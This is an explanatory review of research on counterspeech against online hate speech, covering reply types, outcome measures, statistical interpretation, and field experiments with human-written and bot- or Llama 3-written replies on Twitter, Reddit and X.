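# Chatbot replies to hate speech: how people judge them and which design choices matter

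## What counterspeech is and how its success is measured

Counterspeech is a direct reply that challenges hate speech or supports the people it attacks, while leaving the hateful message up. Volunteers have written such replies for years, some alone and some in organised groups. The #iamhere network, which began in Sweden in 2016, has over 150,000 members, according to The Future of Free Speech's toolkit *About Counterspeech*. The large language models behind chatbots can now write counterspeech too, and researchers have begun to test how their replies affect readers.

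### Hate speech and the case for answering it

Hate speech is expression that attacks or demeans people because of a group they belong to, such as race, religion or gender. The Future of Free Speech gives the example of a child who tells her mother "I hate you", which is not hate speech because her anger is at one person and not at a group. The definition in the United Nations' *Understanding hate speech* covers images, gestures and symbols as well as words, but excludes remarks about states, public officials, religious leaders and tenets of faith. International human rights law has no agreed definition, and studies differ in what they include. In *Echoes of Norms*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a chatbot called Civilbot on posts from the Chinese question-and-answer site Zhihu. They included attacks on people for their region or occupation, so nurses and factory workers count as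 targets in that study.

Definitions of counterspeech also differ. The Dangerous Speech Project, a research group that studies speech likely to inspire violence, requires a direct response to a particular message. It would call a feminist essay that replies to nobody a counternarrative. Nadine Strossen, a former president of the American Civil Liberties Union, counts general education as counterspeech too. The narrower definition suits experiments better because they need a post and a reply to it. Some definitions allow only civil or empathetic replies. Adopting one of these would mean assuming that sarcastic or hostile replies work worse than friendly ones, which several experiments set out to test.

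In the United States, the argument for answering hateful posts rather than deleting them usually starts with Justice Louis Brandeis, who wrote in 1927 that the remedy for harmful speech is "more speech, not enforced silence". Wang and colleagues give more practical reasons: deletion can remove legitimate speech too, platforms wary of this set their filters cautiously and then miss hate that is only implied, and users can move to a site with looser rules. *Understanding Counterspeech for Online Harm Mitigation* (Chung, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2024), a review of 100 publications, lists another advantage, which is that a reply needs no action from the platform or the police.

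The Council of Europe's *Combating Hate Speech* (2022) recommends both remedies, with swift removal for speech that the law prohibits and counterspeech, among other measures, for offensive speech that is not severe enough to restrict. There is little evidence that replying works better than deleting, and the preference for replying rests, for now, more on a view of free expression than on results. Buerger (2024), in *Counterspeech*, observes that neither Brandeis nor the platform executives who have praised counterspeech cited any such evidence. In one experiment she reviews, deleting hateful comments made later commenters less hostile, while replying to the hateful comments had no significant effect.

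### Three audiences

A reply to a hateful post can reach the poster, the target of the attack, and bystanders who read the exchange, and it can succeed with some of them while failing with others. For example, if a poster writes that immigrants are stealing the country's resources, someone might answer with figures showing that migrants pay more into public finances than they take out. The poster may dismiss the figures, but a bystander who had never thought about the matter may learn something, and an immigrant reading the thread may be glad that somebody objected.

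The example is invented, but the pattern is plausible. In *Considerations for Successful Counterspeech*, a guide based on a study of Twitter between 2014 and 2016, Benesch, Ruths and colleagues observed that fact-checking usually fails with the original speaker. People with entrenched views tend to fit new facts to the conclusion they already hold, which psychologists call motivated reasoning. Benesch and colleagues add that facts may still help an uninformed audience, though they found this hard to prove. Chung and colleagues describe a similar split between two experiments. Correcting false claims made potential perpetrators more willing to regard violence as legitimate in one experiment, and gave targets support in the other.

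Benesch and colleagues define success separately for the person who posted the hate speech and for bystanders. Signs of success with the poster are an apology, a retraction or a deleted post. Signs of success with bystanders are a long conversation that stays civil, or other people joining in with counterspeech. They focused on posters because effects on them are easier to study, though they suspected that the effect on bystanders matters more.

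Most of the counterspeakers Buerger and her colleagues interviewed would agree with that suspicion. They write for the people watching, and some mainly hope to reach the "movable middle", readers without firm opinions on the subject. Changing the mind of someone who posts hate speech is harder, but it happens. Megan Phelps-Roper used Twitter to spread her church's hatred of gay people, but strangers' replies there gradually led her to doubt it, and she eventually left the church.

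### Kinds of reply and choices of design

The usual list of eight reply types comes from *Counterspeech on Twitter* (2016), the Dangerous Speech Project's field study on which the guide is based. Most of the examples below are adapted from replies that Chung and colleagues wrote to one invented post about immigrants stealing resources.

| Kind of reply | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | Corrects a false claim | Migrants pay in more than they take out. |
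| Contradiction | Points out hypocrisy or inconsistency | Stealing resources? Think what the Empire took from its colonies. |
| Warning of consequences | Names harm to others or trouble for the poster | Posts like this can bring the police to your door. |
| Identification | Claims common ground with the poster or the target | I'm British and life is hard for me too, but immigrants didn't cause it. |
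| Denunciation | Labels the post as hateful or dangerous | That is racist, and it's unacceptable. |
| Humour | Uses a joke, a caricature or sarcasm | Do the Spanish say this about you on holiday? |
| Tone | Relies on a manner, such as warmth | We're lucky to have them. Our hospitals need their skills. |
| Use of media | Answers with a picture or video | A cartoon that makes the claim look silly |

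The entries overlap, and one short reply can combine several. They also describe different aspects of a reply, such as content ("facts"), manner ("tone") and format ("media"). Later researchers have adjusted the list for their own purposes. *Thou shalt not hate* (2018), for instance, divides tone into positive tone and hostile language, and others have added the counter-question. The overlap makes experimental results hard to interpret. If a polite factual reply does better than a sarcastic denunciation, researchers can't tell whether the facts or the politeness made the difference.

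Varying one feature of a reply at a time makes it possible to isolate that feature's effect. Wang and colleagues crossed three features (intent, tone and sentence form) to make eight kinds of reply. Intent is what the writer hopes to change. A reply with cognitive intent aims at beliefs, by giving facts or exposing errors, while one with affective intent aims at feelings, by denouncing the poster or showing solidarity with the target. Tone can vary independently of intent, from friendly and polite (positive) to sharp, mocking or hostile (negative). Sentence form is whether the reply is a question or a statement. For example, "Where did you get that figure?" and "That figure is wrong" make much the same objection in different forms.

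Two more choices are whether to tailor the reply and who its stated author is. A generic reply is prewritten and can go to any hateful post, while a tailored reply draws on the content of one post, its thread or the poster's history. A person used to have to write each tailored reply, which is one reason language models interest researchers here. The same reply can appear to come from a person or from a disclosed bot, an account that is openly automated.

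### Four levels of outcome

Researchers have measured the success of a reply at four levels: how good people think it is, whether they agree with it, what they say they will do, and what they then do.

Rated quality is a judgement about the text. Wang and colleagues asked bystanders whether a reply was convincing and whether it gave strong reasons. Perceived persuasiveness, a reader's guess that a reply would persuade someone, also counts as rated quality. Sometimes only annotators rate the replies. Damo, Cabrio and Villata (2025), in *Effectiveness of Counter-Speech against Abusive Content*, scored 4,214 replies on six qualities, including clarity, evidence and fairness. Replies by experts averaged 1.62, against 1.34 for replies by Twitter users. Damo and colleagues call the scores a measure of effectiveness but acknowledge that someone still has to check whether high-scoring replies change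 what users believe or what posters write.

The next measure is agreement, which can mean that a reader finds the reply credible, endorses its message, or thinks better of the group under attack. A bystander who already rejects the hateful post will probably agree with almost any decent reply, so agreement alone doesn't show that the reply changed their mind. Researchers can detect a change only if they also measure readers' views before the reply or compare them with a group that never saw it.

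Stated intention is what readers say they would do, such as join the discussion or challenge the next hateful post. Wang and colleagues measured willingness to participate and confidence in countering hate together, as behavioural tendencies. Confidence is different from an intention to act, though it may well make action more likely.

Observed behaviour is what people do outside a questionnaire. A poster may delete the message or keep posting slurs, and a bystander may reply or scroll past. Likes and shares are also behaviour, though Chung and colleagues sensibly list them separately from changes in how people treat the targets of hate. In the comments that *Thou shalt not hate* analyses, replies that used identification drew the most likes, but this could mean that they pleased people who already agreed.

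A good result at one level does not establish a good result at the next, because each level requires something more of the reader. A bystander can think a reply is well argued and still reject its conclusion. She can agree with it but feel no need to speak, since someone has already said what she would have said. She can also sincerely intend to answer the next hateful post, then decide against it when faced with an aggressive stranger.

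*Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (2006) measures that last gap by pooling 47 experimental tests of whether changing people's intentions changes their behaviour. According to a summary in *The Intention-Behavior Gap*, a medium-to-large change in intention produced only a small-to-medium change in behaviour.

Questionnaires can still help compare replies. *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* (2021) compares 22 ways of varying a persuasive message across 317 studies, and reports that the relative effectiveness of messages was strikingly similar whether researchers measured attitudes, intentions or behaviour. If one reply raises intentions more than another, that is some reason to expect it to do better in practice too. It is still unclear how much behaviour it will change, or whether the change will be large enough to notice. The finding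 does not justify ranking replies by perceived persuasiveness, which measures people's guesses about a message rather than whether it changed them. Researchers also cannot infer anything about the poster from a bystander's intentions, because the poster has different motives.

A change in behaviour does not necessarily show a change in attitude. Benesch and colleagues describe students at the University of Illinois who attacked their chancellor in racist and misogynist tweets after she declined to cancel classes on a very cold day. Alumni warned them that employers could read what they wrote, and many deleted their posts. This meets the guide's definition of success, but the students may only have been protecting their job prospects. Benesch and colleagues do not know whether such posters stop or carry on under a pseudonym.

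### Reading the numbers

Percentage points measure the difference between two percentages. If 15% of posters delete a hateful message when nobody replies and 20% delete it after a reply, the difference is five percentage points. It is also correct to say that deletion is a third more common after a reply, which sounds much larger.

A rise of 0.4 on a five-point rating scale could be large or trivial, depending on how much people's answers vary. The standard deviation measures roughly how far a typical answer lies from the average. Researchers often divide an effect by it to compare studies that use different scales. By a common convention, an effect of 0.2 standard deviations is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. The change in behaviour in *The Intention-Behavior Gap* was 0.36 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a rise of that size moves an average person from outscoring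 50 people in a group of 100 to outscoring about 64.

A p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least as big as the one in the data if the reply actually made no difference. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant when p is below 0.05. The p-value is not the probability that the finding is wrong, and it doesn't measure how important the finding is, since a very large study can produce a tiny p-value for a trivial gap. A small study can easily miss a real effect. Running many tests also makes false positives more likely. Eight kinds of reply make 28 possible pairs, and if all eight worked equally well, testing every pair at the 0.05 threshold would still produce between one and two "significant" differences on average.

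Cohen's f measures how much several groups differ. It is the standard deviation of the group averages divided by the standard deviation of individuals within the groups. Values of 0.10, 0.25 and 0.40 conventionally count as small, medium and large. With two groups of equal size, f is half the difference between their averages, measured in within-group standard deviations. Wang and colleagues planned their study around an f of 0.175, which in the simplest design means that the kind of reply accounts for about 3% of the variation in ratings. They calculated that they needed at least 48 participants for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size.

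The Civilbot study could use so few participants because it had a within-subjects design, in which each participant sees every version and researchers compare each person's answers with one another. A harsh rater is harsh about every version, so the harshness doesn't distort the comparison. In a between-subjects design, each participant sees only one version, and researchers compare the groups. The drawback of a within-subjects design is that one reply affects how people read the next, and people who see eight in a row may notice contrasts they would miss on a real page. Shuffling the order spreads this influence across the replies but doesn't remove it. If every participant always gets some reply, either design can show which reply did best, but not whether any of them did better than no reply.

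## Replies written by people: what the experiments found

To judge whether a chatbot's replies work, researchers need to compare them with something, most obviously replies written by people. The best evidence on how replies affect posters comes from field experiments on Twitter. Researchers find people who have just posted a hateful message, answer each of them once in public from an account they control, and follow them for about four weeks. They compare these posters with a randomly chosen group that gets no reply.

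### Empathy, humour and warnings

Hangartner, Gennaro and colleagues (2021), in *Empathy-based counterspeech can reduce racist hate speech*, studied 1,350 English-speaking users who had posted racist or xenophobic tweets in the winter of 2020–21. Each user had a 20% chance of receiving each of three kinds of reply and a 40% chance of receiving none. The replies came from six accounts run by people. Each account had about 100 followers and showed no sign of its owner's gender, ethnicity or nationality.

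The empathetic replies pointed to the people the message hurt. One read, "For African Americans, it really hurts to see people use language like this". The warnings mentioned social consequences, as in "Hey, remember that your friends and family can see this tweet too". The humorous replies were pictures of animals with captions such as "Please stop tweeting".

Posters who received an empathetic reply were 8.4 percentage points more likely to delete the original tweet than posters who received no reply, a difference of 0.21 standard deviations. Over the next four weeks, they also sent 1.3 fewer xenophobic tweets on average, a reduction of 0.10 standard deviations. Humorous replies and warnings had smaller effects, none statistically significant.

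The evidence for deletion is stronger than the evidence for a lasting change. The p-value for deletion was 0.009, or 0.053 after adjusting for tests of several outcomes, which just misses the usual threshold. For new xenophobic tweets, it was 0.056 before the adjustment and 0.112 after it. Hangartner and colleagues had planned to analyse xenophobic tweets as a share of everything the poster wrote, not as a separate count, and empathy did not significantly change that share. Posters in the empathy group sent about 92 fewer tweets of all kinds, so they may have tweeted less for a while without becoming any less hateful. The researchers call for more work on such "chilling" effects.

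Humour and warnings may still be useful despite their weak results. Each group had fewer than 300 posters, and the humorous replies showed an animal telling the poster to stop tweeting, which is a rather narrow test of humour. In a later experiment on X with machine-written replies, warnings did better than empathy, the reverse of the earlier ranking.

### Different ways of asking for empathy

Hangartner said in a University of Zurich news release that his team had not found a panacea. According to the release, nobody yet knew whether all empathetic replies work equally well. Several of the same researchers took up that question a year later. *Counterspeech encouraging users to adopt the perspective of minority groups* (Gennaro, Derksen and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of drawing attention to the target's perspective and a plain message of disapproval. The analysis covered 2,102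 posters, most of them probably in the United States.

| Kind of reply | What the poster read | Effect on deletion, compared with no reply |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the target's perspective | An instruction to consider how hurtful the tweet would be to read as, say, an Asian-American | +0.125 standard deviations (p = 0.063) |
| Drawing an analogy | "Think about the last time someone attacked you on Twitter", then a comparison with the target | +0.172 (p = 0.013) |
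| Hearing the target's perspective | A remark that the writer's Asian-American friend gets such tweets and "they hurt every time" | +0.124 (p = 0.050) |
| Disapproval | "I understand you're angry, but you shouldn't use language like this" | +0.061 (p = 0.313) |

Across the three perspective messages, 8.7% of the posters who received one deleted their tweet, compared with 5.1% of those who received no reply. The difference is 0.14 standard deviations and remains significant after adjustment (p = 0.012). Out of every hundred posters who get such a reply, three or four delete a tweet they would otherwise have left up.

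The gain in percentage points is less than half of what Hangartner and colleagues reported, partly because deletion was much more common in their experiment. If 8.4 points equal 0.21 standard deviations, the standard deviation is 40 points, which for a yes-or-no outcome implies that about one poster in five deleted the tweet. Hangartner and colleagues also counted tweets that disappeared before anyone had sent the reply, while Gennaro and colleagues left those out. But the effect was smaller in standard deviations too. The friend's story, the message closest to the original empathetic reply, had an effect of 0.12, compared with 0.21 in the first experiment. The second experiment is larger and its main result is statistically firmer, so its smaller estimate is probably more reliable.

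It did not establish a lasting change either. Over the following four weeks, xenophobic tweets made up 0.3% of posters' tweets after a perspective message and 0.6% in the group that got no reply. A gap of that size could easily arise by chance in these data (p = 0.178).

It is also unclear how much the appeal to perspective matters. None of the three perspective messages did significantly better than disapproval, though the analogy came closest (p = 0.10). The safest conclusion is that a civil message about the target's feelings does better than silence and may or may not do better than civil disapproval. Neither experiment tested whether replies with cognitive intent, such as facts or corrections, would have worked on the same posters.

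Gennaro and colleagues also measured how bystanders reacted. Over the four weeks, hateful tweets that received no reply collected 1.98 likes on average, and tweets answered with a perspective message collected 0.91. The p-value was 0.040, or 0.080 after adjustment, so this is suggestive at best. The researchers recorded zero likes for any deleted tweet, which lowers the average, but the extra deletions among answered tweets would explain only a small part of the gap unless posters mostly deleted their popular tweets. Perhaps the reply made other users reluctant to be seen approving. Getting fewer likes could then have encouraged deletion by giving posters less reason to keep the tweet. The experiment can't show whether posters deleted tweets for this reason or because their views had changed.

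The posters' answers were much less encouraging. Of 418 answers to the counterspeech, 13 were apologetic, 225 were neutral, and 180 repeated the hateful message or attacked the account that had replied. A volunteer who judged her success by these answers would probably give up, although some posters who never answered had deleted their tweets.

### Who sends the reply

Both experiments hid the identity of the person replying. On social media, readers can often see the replier's name, face and number of followers, and these may matter as much as the words. In *Tweetment Effects on the Tweeted* (2017), Munger replied to white Twitter users who had used a racial slur, varying the replying account's apparent race and number of followers. Only a white account with many followers reduced the posters' use of slurs.

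Munger's explanation was that a respected member of the poster's own group can show how its members should behave. But he had deliberately chosen posters whose language was more offensive than that of 75% of a random sample of accounts. In his doctoral dissertation, *The Effectiveness of Counterspeech in Mitigating Online Hate*, Cypris (2024) ran a similar experiment on a wider range of posters.

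Cypris replied to users who had aimed the same racial slur at someone else, excluding anyone he could identify as female or not white. His message began "Hey man, just remember that there are real people who are hurt" and went on to mention the harassment. It came from an account named "Greg", with a light-skinned profile picture, or "Rasheed", with a dark-skinned one. Each account had a version with more than 400 followers and one with ten or fewer. Some posters received no reply.

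Across all 481 posters, only the popular Rasheed made a significant difference. Over four weeks, posters who heard from him used the slur 0.9 times on average, compared with 1.4 times for those who heard from nobody. Posters who had used the slur often in the past responded to Greg instead, though only for a week or two. In the most offensive quarter of his sample, Cypris found the same advantage for a popular white account that Munger had found.

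The two experiments may therefore agree more than they appear to. Someone who rarely uses slurs may be moved by hearing from a person the slur hurts, while a committed racist may care only about the opinion of other white people. The data behind this explanation are thin. Four accounts and three time periods make twelve comparisons before any division into subgroups, and the lowest p-value among the twelve was 0.020. Cypris had planned to recruit 800 posters but had to stop early when Twitter closed its research access. By the fourth week he could no longer see about a quarter of the accounts, so he used the last count he had for each. Twitter was also making replies from accounts with few followers less visible at the time, so some people may never have seen the replies from the unpopular versions of Greg and Rasheed.

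Replying to hate speech may also draw more backlash for some people than for others. Bystanders posted comments supporting the hate speech in 13.4% of the exchanges involving the popular Rasheed, compared with 1.1% for the popular Greg and 9.2% when nobody replied. Most of these groups had fewer than a hundred posters, so the difference between Rasheed and Greg is about a dozen exchanges against one. That is enough to suggest a risk but too few to estimate its size reliably.

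A reply can also draw on someone else's authority. Cypris describes an experiment by Siegel and Badaan (2020) on sectarian hate among Twitter users in Lebanon. Messages that cited religious leaders and a shared Muslim identity reduced hateful posts for a month, while messages that left out the religious leaders, or appealed to national unity, had no effect. The messages came from anonymous accounts, so in principle a writer with no standing in the poster's group could still quote someone who has it.

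### Whether bystanders join in

Two sets of experiments tested whether seeing a reply encourages bystanders to speak up too, and their results appear to contradict each other.

For *Tackling hate speech online*, Jia and Schumann (2025) recruited 250 adults in the UK and analysed answers from 246. Everyone read a short Twitter thread in which one user attacked another with anti-Chinese abuse. Four groups then each saw a different response from a third user, who either educated the attacker, called on others to step in, changed the subject or abused the attacker. A fifth group saw no response. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to do each of eight things, such as report the tweet, comfort the victim, share the abuse or ignore the thread.

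Jia and Schumann predicted nine effects and found one. Replies that changed the subject raised readers' intention to ignore the thread from 3.62 to 4.16, or 0.56 standard deviations. The researchers suggest that readers may take such replies as a sign that the abuse isn't serious.

That may be right, but diversion may not be unusual in this respect. The group that saw the educational reply rated ignoring the thread at 4.10, almost as high. Jia and Schumann had not planned to test that difference, and their exploratory comparison of all five groups narrowly missed its strict threshold. A good reply could also make people more willing to scroll past because somebody has already dealt with the problem.

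The lack of other effects is only weak evidence that the replies did nothing. With about 50 people in each group, the planned tests could reliably detect only differences of at least roughly 0.6 standard deviations, around three times the size of the deletion effect in Hangartner and colleagues' experiment. About half of the participants had a Chinese background and so belonged to the group under attack. They may have reacted differently from bystanders with no personal stake.

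Cypris, by contrast, found that counterspeech emboldened bystanders. He built a mock social media forum and invited 856 people in Germany to visit it up to five times over two weeks. On each visit they saw 16 news headlines, four of which had hateful comments underneath. For the first three visits, one group saw other users challenge three of the four hateful comments, while the other group saw only neutral replies or none. Cypris then counted how often participants challenged a hateful comment that nobody else had challenged.

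Across all visits, participants in the counterspeech group spoke up 20.2% of the time, compared with 15.5% in the other group. The gap was 7.5 percentage points on the first visit, shrank to one or two points on the next two, and widened again on the last two, when neither group saw any counterspeech. Cypris had meant to remove it only on the fifth visit, but a programming error removed it on the fourth as well. People may have felt less need to speak up while others were doing so, and then stepped in when those others fell silent, but Cypris did not test that explanation. The changes in the gap could also be noise.

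The most important difference between the two studies is that Jia and Schumann asked people what they would do, while Cypris gave them a comment box and counted what they wrote. The two studies agree on intentions. When Cypris also asked his participants how likely they would be to criticise a hateful comment in a hypothetical scenario, the groups gave nearly identical answers, about 3.5 on a seven-point scale.

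Researchers usually worry about the opposite result, that intentions will change and behaviour won't. The results probably differed because the two questions concerned different places. Participants who had seen counterspeech were much more inclined to say that users of this forum speak out against hate speech, with an average rating of 4.4 out of 7 on the first visit compared with 3.1 in the other group. The hypothetical scenario was set elsewhere and concerned other targets, so what they had learned about this forum may not have seemed relevant. A question about "a forum" in general can miss a change that is specific to one forum, though this doesn't make intentions useless as a measure.

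The comparison groups also differed. Jia and Schumann compared counterspeech with silence, whereas many of Cypris's comparison participants saw people reply to hate as if nothing were wrong. If changing the subject does make readers more passive, part of the effect Cypris found may come from neutral replies discouraging people rather than counterspeech encouraging them. A third group that saw no replies would have settled this.

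Sample size and repetition matter too. Cypris collected 3,605 observations, and his participants could see nine examples of counterspeech before it stopped. But repetition can't be the whole explanation, because he found a similar effect in an experiment where 866 students and retired people read hateful comments about Czechs and Faroe Islanders and saw at most a single reply. Those who saw someone challenge the first comment were more likely to challenge both that comment and a second one that nobody had answered. Once again, they did not say they were any more likely to do so in daily life. Whether the person they saw speak up belonged to their own group made no overall difference.

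It is less certain that bystanders behave this way on a real platform. Cypris cites an experiment by Miškolci and colleagues on Slovak Facebook pages, in which bystanders wrote more comments supporting Roma people after the researchers posted counterspeech. He points out that the replies may have led Facebook to show the thread to more people, some of whom would have spoken up anyway. His own experiment on Twitter did not find that counterspeech prompted others to post counterspeech. The readers there were mostly followers of the poster or of the person attacked, and a hateful poster's followers are unlikely to speak up against the post.

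### How writers rate their own replies

Volunteers who reply to hate speech rarely have a control group, so they have to judge for themselves whether a reply was good. In *Perceiving and Countering Hate*, Ping, Hawdon and Rho (2024) asked 458 English-speaking adults to each reply to three hateful posts from a pool of 900. The posts attacked people for their race, gender, religion, sexual orientation or disability. Participants then rated how satisfied they were with their reply, how effective they thought it was and how hard it had been to write.

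Except when the post was about gender, people who belonged to the group under attack were generally more satisfied with their replies, thought them more effective and found them easier to write. Writers also rated longer replies and empathetic ones as more effective, though they found the empathetic ones harder to write.

The writers rated their own replies, and no poster or bystander judged them. People who feel strongly may write more and rate the result higher. The Twitter experiments give some support to the writers' instinct about empathy, but less to their instinct about identity. A Black user with few followers might well feel that he was the right person to answer a racist post, but in Cypris's experiment an account made to look like such a user had no overall effect.

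### Tone and questions

The experiments on Twitter varied what the reply said or who sent it but kept the tone fairly civil, so most of the evidence on tone comes from observational studies of conversations. *Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions* analyses more than 130,000 discussions on German Twitter over four years. Simple opinions without insults preceded the least hate, even when they contained no facts. Sarcasm also sometimes helped, especially where organised extremist groups were active.

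Baider (2023), in *Accountability Issues, Online Covert Hate Speech, and the Efficacy of Counter-Speech*, studied 15,000 annotated comments from Twitter and YouTube. Most of the counterspeech used arguments that drew on things like history, statistics and examples, but most of those arguments had a hostile tone, and the exchanges that followed were mostly negative. Replies that expressed positive emotions seldom got an answer, but when they did, they led to better exchanges.

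Both studies' results favour civil replies, but tone may not be the cause, because people choose their tone to suit the conversation. Vicious threads get more angry replies and would probably have stayed vicious whatever anyone wrote. The German study reduces this problem by comparing similar discussions, but cannot remove it. Jia and Schumann did assign an abusive reply and an educational one at random, but the two differed in content as well as tone, and neither had any of the predicted effects.

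Questions have had even less attention. None of the sample messages from the Twitter experiments is a question. Several are commands ("Think about the last time...", "just remember...") and others are statements about people who are hurt. Gennaro and colleagues happened to send some posters commands and others a statement. They found no significant difference in deletion, but the posters were also asked to think about different things. Their instruction to imagine being the target comes close to a question, because the poster has to work something out.

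A question might work better because it sounds less like a lecture, or worse because it invites the poster to argue. To find out, researchers would have to send some posters "Consider how hurtful this would be if you were Asian-American" and others "How would you feel reading this if you were Asian-American?", then compare how often each group deletes its posts.

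## Machine-written replies sent to hateful posters on X and Reddit

Before language models could write convincing replies, automated accounts answered hostile posts with stock phrases, so the hard part was working out which posts to answer. Researchers have since tested replies that a language model writes for each post. In the main experiment of this kind, these replies did no better than stock messages.

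### Stock phrases on Reddit

Bilewicz, Tempska and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence against hate*, ran a bot for about six months on two Reddit forums, r/MensRights and r/TooAfraidToAsk. It replied to personal attacks on other users, which may or may not be hate speech. It found them with software from Samurai Labs, a Polish company where several of the researchers worked. The software combined machine learning with expert knowledge of language. In a test on 477,851 comments from the same two forums, it was right about more than 93% of the comments it flagged.

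The researchers disguised the bot as an ordinary user. They bought an account with a history of posts, gave it a male username because most people on r/MensRights are men, and made the bot wait three to six minutes before replying. A team member also used the account to chat about jazz albums and octopus habits, because an account that posted only peaceful advice would have looked suspicious.

The bot assembled each reply from prewritten pieces. Some replies expressed disapproval, as in "I kind of get how you feel. but please don't offend anybody". Others appealed to norms of respectful discussion or asked for empathy by reminding the attacker that people are fragile. One of the norm messages was a question ("have you ever thought about how this discussion could be more enjoyable"), but the bot mixed questions with statements, so readers can't tell from the results whether asking a question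 made a difference.

Bilewicz and colleagues then compared the share of each user's comments that were personal attacks in the 60 days before the reply and the 60 days after it. The share fell from 2.3% to 1.7% after disapproval, from 2.1% to 1.4% after an appeal to norms, and from 2.5% to 2.0% after an appeal to empathy. Among 437 users of other forums who received no reply, it rose from 1.9% to 2.0%. Each fall was significantly larger than the change in the comparison group and amounted to about one fewer attack in every 150 to 200 comments. The three kinds of message did not differ significantly in their effect (p = 0.68).

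The bot may not have caused all of this. Bilewicz and colleagues did not assign users at random, and the 454 people who received replies used different forums from the comparison group and were more aggressive to begin with. The bot also replied just after an attack, whereas the comparison group's dates were random, and people often calm down on their own after a bad spell. The researchers kept only users who commented at least as often afterwards as before, which excludes anyone who left the site angry or commented less. They did compare trends on r/MensRights with those on similar forums, and report that the comparison supports their result.

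A larger, randomized experiment gives less reason for optimism. In *Reducing the rate of personal insults in social media with bystander bots* (Hemphill, Burton and colleagues, 2026), software identified 26,298 Reddit users who posted personal insults between November 2019 and April 2020. The researchers assigned 2,955 of them to receive a reply. A bot picked each reply at random from 35 messages the team had written, such as "We appreciate your opinions, but not your aggressive language". Here too, the bot accounts looked like those of ordinary users.

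People who received a reply were just as likely to insult someone in the following week as people who didn't. On average, they posted between 1.17 and 1.28 insults, depending on the kind of message, compared with 1.14 in the group that got no reply. In their abstract, Hemphill and colleagues nevertheless describe automated replies as effective and appreciation as the best strategy. They base this on more complicated models, in which people who had insulted others a lot posted fewer insults after a reply. But insults did not become a smaller share of what these people wrote, and the researchers acknowledge that the group may simply have become less active. Occasional insulters who received an appreciative message were, if anything, more likely to insult someone again. The clear benefit that Bilewicz and colleagues reported therefore did not appear with random assignment. The two studies also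 used different messages, so this does not prove that the earlier result was an artefact.

### Generic and tailored replies on X

A stock phrase ignores what the poster wrote. Bär, Maarouf and Feuerriegel (2024), in *Generative AI may backfire for counterspeech*, tested whether tailored replies from a language model would work better. They published their plan before collecting the data, and the paper is still a preprint.

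On weekdays between 7 June and 26 July 2024, the researchers searched X for posts containing slurs and other keywords, then checked the matches by hand. They considered only original posts by people who had posted at least five times in the past week. They randomly assigned each poster to one of five groups with equal probability, and the final analysis covered 2,664 people, or about 530 per group. One group received no reply. People in the other four groups each received one public reply, which was either generic or tailored and either appealed to empathy or warned of consequences.

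For the generic replies, the researchers wrote five messages of each kind. One warning reads, "The internet has a long memory, and today's post could easily become tomorrow's regret", and then advises the poster to protect "your future self". One empathetic message asks the poster to imagine "those words aimed at you or someone you love".

Llama 3, an open model from Meta, wrote the tailored replies. The researchers gave it the hateful post and told it to identify why the post was harmful, its context, and either how the target might feel or what consequences the poster might face. They then had it write two or three short sentences in a respectful tone. When someone asked why Muslims in his community hated Christians so much, Llama 3 wrote that it was unfair to generalise about an entire community and suggested "building bridges, not stereotypes".

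The researchers sent all the replies from accounts they had set up at least three months earlier. The accounts had unisex English names and a history of harmless posts about things like sunsets. The posters saw no notice that a machine had written the replies.

Bär and colleagues followed the posters for two weeks. They recorded whether each person deleted the original post, and they used a classifier to count hateful posts among up to 100 of the person's most recent ones. They also compared each person's average toxicity before and after the reply, using Google's Perspective API, which scores how rude or hostile a text is.

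| Reply | Posters who deleted the post | Hateful posts per person afterwards | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.13% | 9.07 | +3.44% |
| Generic empathy | 3.94% | 9.20 | +2.99% |
| Tailored empathy | 3.74% | 8.18 | +9.74% |
| Generic warning | 7.72% | 8.04 | +1.88% |
| Tailored warning | 5.21% | 9.16 | +4.54% |

These are raw averages. The statistical tests adjust for differences between posters, such as account age and how much hate they had posted before, so the adjusted estimates differ a little from the gaps in the table.

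Only two results differed significantly from sending no reply. Generic warnings reduced hateful posts by 1.03 per person (p = 0.022), and tailored empathy made posters 2.89 percentage points less likely to delete the original post (p = 0.0345). None of the replies had a significant effect on toxicity.

Bär and colleagues also compared tailored replies with generic ones. People who received a tailored warning posted 0.84 more hateful messages than those who received a generic one (p = 0.032). Toxicity rose 2.80 percentage points more after tailored empathy than after generic empathy (p = 0.048). Tailored and generic replies did not differ significantly in their effect on deletion.

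### Does generative AI backfire?

A reply backfires if the poster behaves worse than he would have with no reply. The only significant backfire was the drop in deletions after tailored empathy messages. The generic messages, which people wrote, lowered deletion by nearly the same amount (2.62 points, p = 0.055), though that result just missed significance at the 0.05 level. If there is a problem, it lies with these appeals to empathy rather than with the use of a machine to write them.

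Tailored warnings don't seem to have backfired either. They did worse than generic warnings, but people who received them posted about as much hate as people who received nothing (9.16 posts compared with 9.07). After statistical adjustments, all four groups that received a reply posted slightly less hate than the group that didn't.

Even the gap between the two kinds of warning was no longer significant (p = 0.107) when Bär and colleagues allowed effects to differ for subscribers to X Premium, whose posts the platform promotes. In the same analysis, tailored empathy had a worse effect on subscribers' hateful posting than on other people's. This could easily be chance, but it could also mean that people who pay for a bigger audience are harder to shame.

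Chance could plausibly explain all of these results. Comparing four kinds of reply with silence on three outcomes takes 12 tests, and comparing tailored replies with generic ones takes another six. If no reply made any difference, about one of those 18 tests would still be significant at the 0.05 threshold. Four were, but that is weaker evidence than it seems because the tests share the same people. If the generic-warning group happened to contain calmer posters, that alone would make generic warnings look better than silence and tailored warnings look worse than generic ones. A standard correction for 18 tests would require a p-value below about 0.003, and all four p-values are well above that.

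The experiment also can't separate the effect of tailoring from the effect of machine authorship, because people wrote all the generic replies and Llama 3 wrote all the tailored ones. Separating the two effects would have required both tailored replies written by people and generic replies written by a machine.

The tailored warnings also differ from the generic ones in content. The generic warnings mostly concern the poster's own interests, such as jobs, relationships and regret. The tailored warnings usually begin by accusing the poster of something. One, sent to a poster who had insulted Islam, says that "this kind of hate speech" can lead to violence against Muslims, and only then mentions his reputation. A poster might take a generic warning as advice but feel the need to defend himself against a tailored one.

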